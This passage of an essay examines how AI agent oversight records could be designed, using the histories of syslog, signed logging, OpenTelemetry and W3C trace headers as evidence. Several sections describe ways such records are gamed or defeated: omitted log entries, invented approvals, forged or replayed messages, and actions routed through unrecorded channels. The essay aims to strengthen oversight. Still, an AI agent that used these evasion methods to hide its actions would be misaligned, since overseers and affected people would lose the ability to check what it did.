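# What software observability standards teach about building agent oversight infrastructure

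## Agents, records and standards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and services. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies to its user, an agent also acts outside the conversation, for example by buying a ticket, sending an email or changing a file. Overseeing an agent requires records of what it did and on whose behalf, and standards for those records are still being drafted.

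Similar records have long existed, though. For decades, software engineers have developed shared formats for the data that running programs emit about their behaviour, and regulators of drug factories and stockbrokers have written rules about who must keep which records. How those standards and rules fared is probably the best evidence we have of how a standard for AI agents would fare.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside agents and shape how they interact with the world. The paper compares these to traffic lights and speed cameras, which change the road, whereas a training course changes the driver. Agent oversight infrastructure is the part that lets people find out what an agent did, trace the action to a person or firm that can answer for it, and intervene if necessary.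 It includes identifiers for agents, logs, the formats that make one company's logs intelligible to another, and the organisations that hold the logs. A company can use some of this infrastructure alone, for example to review its own agent's actions, but an identifier is useful only once other parties recognise it.

### One trip and its records

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a work trip to Lisbon. The agent calls three services: an airline's booking system, a hotel site and a payment processor. A fourth company runs the agent and offers it to the user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this company the deployer. According to the paper, the deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while each service sees only its own dealings with the agent.

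| Party | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the agent's replies, confirmation emails | Most of the steps in between |
| Deployer | Every input to the agent and every call it made | What each service did internally |
| Airline | The search, the seat, the passenger's name | The user's instruction, the hotel booking |
| Hotel | The room, the dates, the guest's name | The user's instruction, the flight |
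| Payment processor | The card, the amounts, the payees | Whether the user approved the purchases |

The deployer has the fullest view of an agent's activity but may choose not to record it. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers already sold business customers language models with no logging of inputs or outputs. The deployer can also be two companies, since *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes an application's developer from the host that runs the underlying model. Both receive usage data, but users and application developers often expect the host not to look at or use it.

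The airline's record may be less informative than the table suggests. OpenAI's Operator, the opening example in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a person would. An airline could easily have logged its visit as an ordinary customer's. Kolt treats the user's position as a familiar problem of delegation, in which whoever does the work knows more about it than whoever asked for it.

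### Logs, traces and audit trails

Telemetry is the data that running software emits about its own behaviour. The program that produces a record is the emitter, and the program that receives it is the collector. The simplest kind of telemetry is a log, a time-ordered series of records of single events. A line in the airline's log might record that a request for flights to Lisbon arrived at 09:14:07 and succeeded. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, points out that such lines usually lack context. For example, nobody could tell from the airline's line that the request belonged to the same task as a hotel booking a minute later.

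A trace supplies that link by recording one request or task across all the programs that handled it. It consists of spans, each of which records one timed step. For the Lisbon trip, the first span, called the root, would cover the whole job from instruction to confirmation. Separate spans beneath it would cover the flight search, the seat purchase, the hotel and each payment. Every span has a name, times and attributes, which are named fields such as `server.address` (the machine that the program called) or `http.response.status_code` (200 if the call worked). The dozen sample attributes in OpenTelemetry's primer describe web requests in some detail, including the browser version, but none identifies the person for whom a program made the request. OpenTelemetry has since been working on agreed names for the attributes of AI agents.

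A single company can join up a trace with routine engineering work. Joining up a trace that crosses an airline, a hotel and a payment processor also requires a common format, an identifier that each program passes along with its request, and a reason for each company to share its spans.

An audit trail is a record kept so that someone else can later check who did what, and when. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* in its glossary as "a chronological record of system activities", and the airline's ordinary log would meet that definition. Oversight needs the stricter definition from the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for the payment card industry. That definition requires an "independently verifiable trail" from which a reviewer can reconstruct a transaction from inception to final result. An auditor who started from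 the card payment would have to be able to work back to the user's request and forward to the ticket without taking the deployer's word for it.

### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* appeared in January 2024, when agents still sometimes struggled with simple tasks, and it remains a common starting point for proposals about agent records. The paper defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It sets out three measures.

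An agent identifier is a mark that shows another party that an AI agent is involved, and perhaps which one. In a request to an airline's booking system, it could be a single extra header, like those that web requests already carry. Someone has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent may use, and the user and companies behind it. The airline could then refuse agents that have no identifier or whose card lacks a certain security guarantee. The practice of automated visitors identifying themselves to websites began with web crawlers.

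Real-time monitoring runs automated checks while the agent works and can flag or block an action. It suits rules that a program can test immediately, such as a spending limit for the trip. It can also pause a large purchase until the user confirms it, much as banks hold suspicious payments. It does not require anyone to store anything, which matters to customers with trade secrets. However, it catches only the problems that someone can recognise at that moment.

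Activity logs support investigation after the fact by recording some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs, in as much detail as the risk seems to justify. Chan and colleagues suggest that both deployers and services could keep them, since the deployer's log may be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the service's log may give more insight into the tool's own impacts. Some logs would have to be kept long after the agent is retired. If a hiring agent is biased, for example, the pattern may appear only after years and across many employers.

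The paper is an early proposal that neither builds nor tests a system, and it does not advocate immediate implementation. It also acknowledges gaps. An agent that clicks through the public website can skip the interface where a service would check for an identifier, and a user who runs an agent on private hardware has no deployer to keep a log. Logging has a drawback even if everything works, because once agents do much of what people used to do themselves, a log of the agent is close to a log of the person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a security concern: a complete log may gather the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and retrieved personal data in one place, making it a valuable target for thieves.

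Chan and colleagues suggest, as one mitigation, starting with voluntary standards so that people can learn where the benefits of visibility outweigh its drawbacks before any law requires it. They concede that a voluntary standard might not reveal malicious use. That seems right, since the companies most likely to follow one are those that mean to behave well, or at least want to look as if they do.

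### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as NIST AI 800-4, gives a better picture of current practice. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

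The gap most relevant to agent records is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring AI systems after release. One attendee complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know what to measure, or whether anyone had vetted the commercial tools.

Attendees also described logging as fragmented across distributed infrastructure. When parts of a system run on different machines under different owners, each part keeps its own log, and the logs are hard to combine into one account. The Lisbon trip is a small example of this problem, and a company with thousands of agents that call one another has it on a much larger scale. At that scale, according to one paper in the review, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at once.

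Some of the trouble comes from incentives, which better software would not change. Attendees saw little reward for reporting incidents and said that some parties have reasons to hold back "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". Customers may not pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Stein and colleagues had already asked who bears the cost, and warned that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right.

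Attendees also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people use it for control. Rao and colleagues give it only one sentence, but a simple example shows how it would apply. If a regulator judged deployers by the share of purchases whose records had an "approved by user" field filled in, the easiest response would be to have the software fill in the field every time.

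This is good evidence that the complaints exist but weak evidence of how common each one is. NIST staff took notes but made no recordings, and the participants were already interested in monitoring. Operational and compliance monitoring, where most record-keeping for oversight would belong, drew a smaller share of the comments than other topics. The literature review stopped at June 2025. Standards bodies have since begun drafting guidance on agent logging and authorization, but Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that none of the drafts they could read specifies which records would show whether a particular claim about an agent is true.

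### Observability and oversight

One attendee at the NIST workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. The two differ largely in who wants the data.

OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. The intended users are the system's own developers and operators. A system is well instrumented if developers can troubleshoot an issue without adding more instrumentation. An operator whose flight bookings keep failing wants a truthful record of the failures, will pay for it, and has no motive to falsify it.

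Oversight serves people outside the operator, such as a regulator, a customer, a court, or an airline that received a fraudulent booking. The operator may prefer that they learn nothing. The same span can serve both observability and oversight, but good observability does not automatically provide oversight, because the operator decides what the telemetry includes and how long to keep it.

Zhao and colleagues use an invented firm to show what an outsider would need to check a claim about an agent. The firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. They first narrow this to the checkable claim that, in March, every outgoing email with an attachment fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a relevant log. For one email, all three logs agree. For a second, the agent's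 log shows that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval, so this email alone contradicts the claim. For a third, the permission server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email fell within an approved permission.

One authenticated violation refutes a claim that an agent never sent a prohibited email, but confirming the claim requires proof that the records include every email. Cryptography does not supply that proof. A signed log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one will expose later tampering, but, as Zhao and colleagues write, "no field reveals an event that was never written". They distinguish integrity (nobody altered the entries) from completeness (nothing is missing), and argue that testing completeness requires a second record that the agent does not write and that every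 relevant action must reach. A log's coverage is the percentage of the events it should contain that were actually recorded, and it cannot be established from the log alone.

In their example, however, the second record belongs to the firm's own mail gateway, so it is independent of the agent but not of the firm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a NIST centre has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with, and the same limit applies to that proposal. It also applies to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which asks that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct an agent's actions but makes the deployer responsible for protecting the logs. These measures deal with an agent that misbehaves or that an attacker has taken over. If the deployer has something to hide, the outsider needs a record from someone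 else, which for the Lisbon trip means the airline, the hotel and the payment processor.

### What a standard can require

Writers of technical standards use a few capitalised words to show how binding each item is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these words for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may ignore the item for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY means that the item is optional, but programs with and without it must still be able to work together.

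That rule makes sense for interoperation, but it is awkward for oversight because if a standard for agent records makes the "on whose behalf" field optional, a collector that refuses every record without it breaks the standard. Making the field a MUST is also difficult, because Bradner asks authors to use the word sparingly, where interoperation requires it or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. Two programs can exchange records without knowing who the user was, so the case for a mandatory field has to rest on harm, and people will disagree about that.

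A MUST also does not oblige anyone to adopt the standard. Zhao and colleagues note that the requirements in a current draft on agent authorization bind implementations of that draft but create no legal duty. A company that ignores them has a nonconforming product, but faces no further consequence unless a customer, a law or a gatekeeper imposes one. A gatekeeper is a party that can refuse service to anyone who does not supply the record. If every airline turned away agents without identifiers, any agent dealing with airlines would need one, even though the standard was formally voluntary.

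A legal duty often specifies less about format than a standard does. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. It names purposes for the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation, but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. These requirements are not yet in force. An amendment that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes postponed the start for one large group of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AI built into certain regulated products follows in August 2028. An agent that books trips probably falls outside the high-risk category.

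Law and industry standards can also each supply part of the requirements for record-keeping. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points to vehicle software, where a United Nations regulation and an industry standard together already demand end-to-end traceability. It finds no equivalent for agents in power systems, robotics or communication networks. The paper expects the first requirement that spans such fields to come only after an incident forces it. That is a guess, but it can be partly checked against record-keeping rules in other industries.

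The same four questions apply to syslog, a format in which computers have logged events for decades, and to the messages that US brokers must preserve for their regulators, though the two have little in common. The first is who paid for the records and who benefited, since a party that pays for someone else's benefit has little reason to do more than the minimum. The second is what was mandatory, whether because a standard or law required it or because a gatekeeper refused anything that did not comply. The third is how people extended the format when they needed fields its designers had not foreseen, and whether old and new programs still worked together afterwards (backward compatibility). The fourth is how people gamed the requirement, meaning that they met it or appeared to meet it while defeating its purpose. For example, a deployer could leave the hotel booking out of the log, invent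 an approval, write "unknown" in the user field, or have the agent make the booking through a channel that nobody records.

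## Syslog, the log format that spread before it was specified

Syslog lets programs and devices report events as short text messages, which it saves to a file or sends to another machine. Eric Allman wrote it in the 1980s while working on Sendmail, a program that delivers email between computers. In the mailing-list post *Mailer History*, Allman (2024) explains that he deliberately made it generic so that other services could use it. Other services did adopt it, and it spread to other operating systems and to routers, switches and printers.

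Syslog spread without an agreed specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) first published a description of it in *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001), which recorded what existing programs already did. Engineers usually call the document RFC 3164, after its number in the IETF's Request for Comments series.

According to Lonvick, syslog's simplicity greatly helped it spread. A device can start sending messages before anyone has set up a machine to receive them. Each message travels as a single packet over UDP, an internet protocol that does not check whether packets arrive, and the receiver sends no acknowledgement. The packets go to port 514, a number that tells the receiving machine which program should handle them. Any packet sent to that port counts as a valid syslog message, even if it contains only the words "Use the BFG!", which is one of Lonvick's examples.

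The explanation is plausible, though Lonvick did not test it, and syslog probably also spread because it came with Berkeley's version of Unix. It was also easy to adopt and useful to its adopters, who were not recording anything for outsiders. A programmer could add syslog messages with little effort and had "total control" over what triggered them, while the staff who ran the machines got one place to look when something broke.

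### The priority number

Almost the only thing that syslog messages have in common is a number in angle brackets at the start, the priority, which combines two codes. The facility, from 0 to 23, shows what kind of program sent the message: 2 is the mail system, 4 is security, and 16 to 23 are free for local use. The severity runs from 0 for an emergency to 7 for debugging details. The sender multiplies the facility by 8 and adds the severity, so a message from facility 20 with severity 5 ("notice") has the priority

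20 × 8 + 5 = 165.

The receiver divides the number by 8 to recover the two codes. For example, 165 gives a quotient of 20, which is the facility code, and a remainder of 5, which is the severity code. Because there are exactly eight severities, each pair of codes produces a different number.

A collector can therefore put security messages in one file and alert someone to emergencies without interpreting the text. However, Lonvick found that various operating systems used four different facilities (4, 10, 13 and 14) for security and audit messages. Messages that arrive without a priority cause another problem. A relay, which is a machine that passes messages on, must give them priority 13, which is also the priority of an ordinary notice from a user program. Someone who reads the log later cannot tell whether the sender or the relay set it.

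### What the loose format cost

Suppose that someone logged in as maria tries and fails to gain administrator powers on an airline's booking server. In the format that Lonvick recommends but does not require, the record might look like this:

```
<34>Oct 11 22:14:15 booking1 su: 'su root' failed for maria on /dev/pts/8
```

The priority 34 is 4 × 8 + 2, which marks a critical security message. The line then gives the local time, the machine, the program (`su`, which switches a user to another account) and free text. The time has no year or time zone. Lonvick reports that administrators who kept logs for long periods ran scripts to add the year afterwards, or inserted a record with the current year into the file so that a reader could date the records around it.

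A bigger problem was that many devices did not follow even this layout. Rainer Gerhards, who develops a widely used syslog program called rsyslog, kept receiving complaints that it had misread messages. Gerhards (2008), in *syslog parsing in rsyslog*, explains why with this example:

```
<144>Tue Sep 23 11:40:01 taghost sample message
```

The word `taghost` could be the name of a machine, with `sample` as the program and `message` as the text. It could also be the program, if the sender left out the machine's name, and the text would then be `sample message`. Gerhards thinks a human would choose the second reading, but a parser has no basis for that choice.

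Another message, from what Gerhards calls a mainstream vendor, began with `<130> [ERROR] iapp_socket_task.c 399:` and had no time or machine name. Gerhards could not work out whether `[ERROR]` was the program's name or part of the text. The priority doesn't resolve this, and it doesn't quite match the text, since 130 is 16 × 8 + 2 and the 2 means "critical", one step more severe than "error".

None of these messages broke a rule, because RFC 3164 only provides information. Gerhards points out that nobody can comply with such a document, though marketing departments claimed that their products did.

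Without these rules, whoever received the messages had to handle the variations. Gerhards first advised reconfiguring the sending device. If that wasn't possible, the collector could ignore the time and machine name in the message and instead record when it arrived and which machine delivered it. This works less well behind a relay, because the collector then sees only the relay's name. Later versions of rsyslog let users write a separate parser for each device whose messages were hard to parse, and Gerhards's company, Adiscon, offered to write these parsers for a fee.

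### The same event in RFC 5424

Gerhards also wrote the replacement. Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, or RFC 5424, sets out a real standard with a fixed order of fields. While preparing it, he found that existing versions of syslog agreed on nothing except the priority number at the start. He therefore kept the number and its meaning, so that old collectors could at least sort new messages into the right files. If the booking server's clock runs on UTC, the failed login becomes:

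```
<34>1 2026-10-11T22:14:15.003Z booking1.example.com su - ID47 - 'su root' failed for maria on /dev/pts/8
```

| Field | Old format | RFC 5424 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | `<34>` | `<34>` | Security, critical |
| Version | None | `1` | Which version of the header this is |
| Time | `Oct 11 22:14:15` | `2026-10-11T22:14:15.003Z` | Now with year, milliseconds and time zone (`Z` is UTC) |
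| Machine | `booking1` | `booking1.example.com` | Now preferably the full domain name |
| Program | `su` | `su` | What produced the message |
| Process | None | `-` | Often the number of the running process; missing here |
| Message type | None | `ID47` | A label for events of the same kind |
| Structured data | None | `-` | Named fields; none here |
| Text | `'su root' failed…` | `'su root' failed…` | Free text, as before |

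The dash stands for a missing value and keeps the later fields in their places. This solves the `taghost` problem, because a parser that finds a dash in place of the machine's name treats the name as missing.

It does not show why the value is missing. For the program's name, Gerhards allows a dash if the device does not know the name, if the name does not apply, or if a "local policy decision" keeps the device from providing it. Someone checking the record would want to treat a refusal differently from ignorance, but both produce the same character. The rules for the time are stricter, and a sender may use the dash only if it cannot obtain the time. Gerhards adds that this "should not be used as an excuse for lazy implementations". A collector has no way to enforce that, though. The grammar accepts even this message:

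```
<13>1 - - - - - -
```

A syslog record can conform to the standard with only a priority, a version and six missing values. Such a record is merely useless to an operator trying to fix a server, but it would be an easy way to game a system that counts conforming records.

Converting old messages also creates false precision. Gerhards suggests that a program converting an old message to the new format add the current year, and he allows it to use the collector's own time zone. The resulting timestamp looks like one the sender recorded, although part of it is a guess.

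### Registered names, private names and free text

Structured data is RFC 5424's main extension point, meaning a place where people can add fields without changing the standard. It consists of elements in square brackets, each with a name and a list of values. An airline that wanted to record whom a booking program was acting for could write:

```
[booking@32473 onBehalfOf="user-881" approved="yes"]
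```

The number after the @ sign is a private enterprise number, which an organisation obtains from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA has set aside 32473 for examples like this one. A company with its own number can invent as many element names as it likes without asking anyone or clashing with another company's names.

Names without an @ sign are meant for everyone, and the IETF must review each new one. Once IANA has registered a name, nobody may change its meaning. For example, one registered field gives a clock's possible error in microseconds, and engineers who later wanted nanoseconds would have to register a new field. An old collector may therefore find unknown fields in a new message, but it won't misread the fields it knows.

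IANA's *syslog Parameters* (2001), the public register, lists only nine element names and was last updated in April 2016. RFC 5424 introduced three, which cover clock quality, message origin, and extras such as a sequence number. Two carry digital signatures, and the other four serve network management, alarms and congestion handling. The header is still at version 1.

The register alone does not show whether nine names were enough or whether the review put people off. Private names were probably a large part of the reason, since they took no time to get. They are guaranteed to be unique, but their meanings are not standardized. One airline's `onBehalfOf` might mean the traveller and another's the travel agent, while a third company might call the same thing `principal`. Somebody has to write and maintain a translation table for any collector that receives all three.

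Security vendors often skip structured data and put their own format in the free text. The best-known is the Common Event Format (CEF), from the security company ArcSight. A CEF message starts with `CEF:` and a version number, followed by the vendor, product, product version, event type, event name and severity, separated by vertical bars, and then a list of named values. Syslog programs treat all of this as ordinary text, so it can pass through collectors that support neither CEF nor RFC 5424.

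The drawback is a second format inside the first, and the two can conflict. CEF rates severity from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst, whereas in syslog's priority number 0 is the worst. But the machines in between don't have to support a format carried in the free text, so a vendor can ship it without waiting for them to change.

Good figures for how much syslog traffic uses the 2009 format are hard to find. The IETF's *Rainer Gerhards* page, a list of his publications, shows 39 other RFCs citing RFC 5424, but that measures its standing among people who write standards. rsyslog can read both the older format and the 2009 one, which helps users but also removes some of the pressure on device makers to change. The blog post *The Syslog Hell* complains that too many vendors had not updated their logging "in the past 12 years", presumably counting from 2009. This is one annoyed engineer's impression,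 but it fits the incentives, because the vendor would do the work and mostly other people would benefit.

### Why reliable syslog failed

The IETF had tried to prevent lost messages long before it standardized the format. *Reliable Delivery for syslog* (New and Rose, 2001), or RFC 3195, appeared three months after Lonvick's description. It carried syslog over TCP, which sets up a connection and resends lost packets. It also added BEEP on top of TCP, a general framework for building internet protocols that handles tasks such as authentication and encryption.

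The standard offered two modes. RAW kept the old message format. COOKED split each message into labelled fields, had the receiver accept or reject the message, and required devices to identify themselves. In one of New and Rose's examples, a machine logs in as "buttle" but identifies itself as "tuttle", and the collector rejects it, a check that ordinary syslog lacked.

This required many extra steps. In the RAW example, a device sends two short messages about a heating emergency. The two machines first exchange greetings in XML, agree on a mode and open a channel. Afterwards they close the channel and then the session. Only two of the twelve BEEP messages they exchange contain log entries, whereas over UDP the device would have sent two packets and nothing else.

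That comparison is somewhat unfair to New and Rose, since the greetings happen only once per connection and each later message adds about thirty bytes, which would hardly matter on a busy device. BEEP probably placed a greater burden on programmers, who had to build or find a working library before they could send anything. In December 2002, on the working group's mailing list, Bennett described the available libraries as heavyweight and recalled another developer's problems with them. He suggested plain TCP as an intermediate step. Lonvick had set out the opposing argument that plain TCP would end up needing all of BEEP's features once people wanted encryption and proof of identity.

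Users chose plain TCP. By 2008 Gerhards considered RFC 3195 a failure with "virtually no" implementations. The rsyslog page *RFC 3195* lists rsyslog among the few programs that supported it and warns that servers are hard to find. Lear proposed a simpler replacement in a 2007 draft, also titled *Reliable Delivery for syslog*, which dropped both modes and then expired.

Sending syslog messages over plain TCP also spread without a standard. Gerhards and Lonvick (2012) documented the method for the historical record in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over TCP* and found it "quite interoperable in practice". It had no official port, and the most common choice, TCP port 514, was assigned to another protocol. Many senders marked the end of a message with a line break, so a message that contained a line break could arrive as two messages. If a program logs text from a web form, a stranger might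 be able to add a false record this way. The IETF's steering group advised against using plain TCP for syslog and recommended TLS, which also encrypts web traffic. RFC 5424 requires every implementation to support TLS, but Gerhards and Lonvick wrote three years later that the unencrypted version still appeared to be widely used.

With reliable delivery, a sender has to wait if the collector stops accepting messages, and Gerhards warns that on some systems the whole machine then comes to a standstill. As a compromise, he suggests that the sender deliberately discard messages and report to the collector that it has done so. TCP also confirms only that data reached the other machine, not that the syslog program there processed it. *RELP* (Gerhards, 2008) therefore defines a separate protocol, designed outside the IETF, in which the receiving program acknowledges each message by number. If an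 acknowledgement is lost, the sender transmits the message again, so the log may contain duplicates but should not have gaps.

### Forged, lost and replayed messages

The standards openly document what an attacker can do to syslog over UDP. *syslogd with IETF protocols* (Schütte, 2008) quotes the manual of the standard syslog program, which describes accepting UDP messages as equivalent to "an unauthenticated remote disk-filling service".

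Forging a message takes little skill because nothing ties a message to its sender. Lonvick describes an attacker who stops an important program, which may trigger a message that it has stopped, and then sends a false message that it has restarted. Administrators who see both messages may not check whether the program is running. Okmianski (2009), in *Transmission of Syslog Messages over UDP*, tells receivers not to treat a packet's network address as the sender's identity, since the packet may have come through a relay. The message itself contains the originator's name, but a forger can write any name there. Okmianski recommends against using UDP on an unsecured network.

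Messages can get lost through congestion, or an attacker can intercept them to hide something, and neither leaves a trace over UDP. RFC 5424 partly addresses this with an optional sequence number that starts at 1 and rises with each message, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that a message is missing. If a sender has to drop messages, the RFC recommends dropping the least severe first. It also warns that receivers may cut off long messages, which lets an attacker push the revealing part past the limit, and it advises senders to put important information near the beginning.

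In a replay attack, someone records a machine's normal messages, takes the machine off the network and sends the recording to the collector with new timestamps. The log then shows the machine working normally even though it is offline. Lonvick described this attack in 2001. In 2009, Gerhards repeated the description almost unchanged and noted that the protocol still had no way to detect the attack, although digital signatures could prevent it.

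### Signed syslog

*Signed Syslog Messages* (RFC 5848; Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) added digital signatures to syslog. The sender transmits its ordinary messages as before, but from time to time it also sends a special message called a signature block. The block contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each recent message, the number of the first one, and a signature over the whole block.

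Suppose a server sends messages 1 to 5, followed by a signature block with their five hashes. The collector hashes every message it has received and looks for each signed hash among the results. If it finds matches only for 1, 2, 4 and 5, the unmatched hash shows that message 3 existed and went missing. A forged message matches no signed hash. A replayed copy of message 2 matches a hash that has already been matched, and if the attacker changes the time in the copy, its hash changes too. The collector can run these checks when the messages arrive or years later.

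The scheme can verify a message only if it arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. Syslog did not guarantee this, since old relays had to repair badly formed messages and RFC 5424 itself lets receivers alter control characters and cut off long texts. The scheme was also a poor fit for UDP. At the message size that Kelsey and colleagues give as UDP's recommended limit, one signature block could cover only nine ordinary messages, so signatures would have made up a large share of the traffic.

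Signed syslog, like the signed agent logs Zhao and colleagues discuss, does not reveal events that nobody recorded. The gap at message 3 is detectable only because the server signed a hash of that message. As Kelsey and colleagues write, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases," so the operator can also sign false messages.

Few people seem to have used signed syslog. Martin Schütte built it into NetBSD, a free version of Unix, in 2008, while the standard was still a draft. In *To implement RFC 5848 (Signed Syslog Messages)?*, Schütte (2011) explained to a developer who wanted to add the feature to FreeBSD, a related system, that the final version specified a different encoding for the signatures. He wrote that he had always meant to adapt his code for FreeBSD himself but had never found enough time.

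## OpenTelemetry and the merging of rival tracing standards

A syslog message describes one event on one machine, but a single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each with its own team. When results came back slowly, engineers often couldn't tell which service had caused the delay. Google therefore built Dapper, which followed each request from program to program. OpenTelemetry, today's main open standard for telemetry, descends from Dapper.

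### Tracing inside Google

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Dapper worked. Each request got a random number, the trace ID. Every program that helped with the request recorded its work as a span, with the trace ID and the ID of the span that called it. Dapper could then use these IDs to assemble the spans into a tree.

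The designers of Dapper, Google's tracing system, thought that tracing would keep breaking if it depended on programmers' cooperation, so they put the tracing code into a few libraries that almost every Google program already used to communicate and schedule work. The core was fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and 800 of Java, and only 73 of thousands of programs needed manual changes.

The team estimated that nearly every process at Google supported tracing, but it could not measure the exact share because processes that produced no traces were invisible to Dapper. A few programs went untraced because they communicated in other ways, such as over raw network connections. This is the coverage problem again, although nobody at Google had much reason to hide. Some service owners switched Dapper off because they feared it would slow their programs. The team looked for these cases and found that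 the slowdown was immaterial, and tracing was turned back on every time.

Dapper recorded the names of the functions programs called in one another, but not the contents of the requests, which might be private. It was still useful for checking whether programs used the required authentication and encryption. Sigelman and colleagues considered these checks better assurance than source code audits.

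### Two standards and a merger

Other companies had no set of libraries that all their programs shared. They relied on open-source packages from many developers, and Sigelman (2016) explained that these developers rarely added tracing because they couldn't know which tracing system their users ran. By then Sigelman had co-written OpenTracing, a standard set of functions that any package could call, while the user chose which tracing system did the recording.

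Google then released OpenCensus, which grew out of its internal tracing platform. Josephsen (2019) describes it as the more complete of the two because it came with its own tracing software and also handled metrics, such as the number of requests per second.

Package authors now had to choose between OpenTracing and OpenCensus, even though each was meant to spare them a choice. Sigelman and McLean (2019) wrote in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* that the biggest problem with either project was "the fact that there were two of them". Sigelman told The Register (*Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?*, 2019) that some developers found the choice too confusing, put it off and adopted neither.

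The two projects merged into OpenTelemetry in May 2019, with representatives of Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber on its first committees. Flanders's *OpenTelemetry Overview & Backwards Compatibility of OpenTracing + OpenCensus* lists "Backwards-compatibility" three times in a row among the goals for 2019. The main tool for this was the bridge, software that accepts calls to the old functions and passes them to the new system. A company could install a bridge, leave its existing code alone and convert one package at a time. According to OpenTelemetry's *OpenCensus Compatibility*, this puts most of the breakage into a single step, whose timing the user controls. However, some measurements arrive under new names, and one statistic that OpenCensus calculated is lost because the new format has no place for it.

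The merger took far longer than planned. OpenTelemetry's *A Roadmap to Convergence* set a target of November 2019 for closing both old projects, but OpenTelemetry later recorded that OpenTracing closed in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023. The bridges probably made the delay easier to tolerate, since nobody had to switch before the new software could do what the old software did.

### How a trace crosses from one company to another

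Monitoring vendors and cloud providers used to pass trace IDs along in headers of their own, such as Amazon's `X-Amzn-Trace-Id`, so a trace could end wherever a request reached another vendor's software. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, defined a common header in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). If the agent that books the Lisbon trip asks the airline for flights, its request might include this line:

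```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | Version | Which version of the format this is |
| `0af7…319c` | Trace ID | 32 hexadecimal digits that stay the same for the whole trip |
| `b7ad…3331` | Parent ID | 16 digits for the span that made this request |
| `01` | Flags | The last bit, "sampled", is 1 if the caller may have recorded its part |

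The airline's server starts its own span and records `b7ad…3331` as the parent. If it then queries a seat database, it sends the same trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own span. The header doesn't carry the spans themselves, so each company still has only its own spans.

W3C also set rules for a program that receives a header with a higher version number than its own. The program first checks that the header has at least 55 characters, the length of the value shown above. It then reads the trace ID, the parent ID and the sampled flag from their usual positions, ignores the rest, and writes a version 00 header in its own requests. If the header is too short or one of those three parts is malformed, the program starts a new trace. These rules work because future versions may add fields at the end but not rearrange the existing ones.

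The drawback is that new fields can be lost. Suppose version 01 added a field for the person behind the request. Proxies that only forward the header would preserve the field, but the first version 00 program to handle the request would drop it. The trace would still look complete, and nothing in the header would show later programs that the field had existed.

The draft of the next edition adds a one-bit flag to show that the trace ID is random. Even this small change has caused disagreement. In March 2026 a developer filed an issue, listed by W3C (2026), arguing that the version number should increase because of the flag.

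Trust is a bigger obstacle for oversight. Anyone can write a traceparent header, so W3C treats the flags as recommendations. An attacker could mark every request as sampled and run up the receiver's tracing bill, or reuse trace IDs until the data is useless. A service may therefore discard the incoming ID and start a new trace, although W3C asks vendors to keep such restarts rare. An airline has little reason to trust a header from an unknown sender. Traces seem likely to break between companies, where an investigator would need them.

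### Vendor data in tracestate

Some tracing vendors need to pass along data that doesn't fit into traceparent. W3C gave them a second header, tracestate, as an extension point. Its example involves two invented vendors, Congo and Rojo. A program that uses Congo sends the first line below to a program that uses Rojo, which sends the second line onward:

```
tracestate: congo=t61rcWkgMzE
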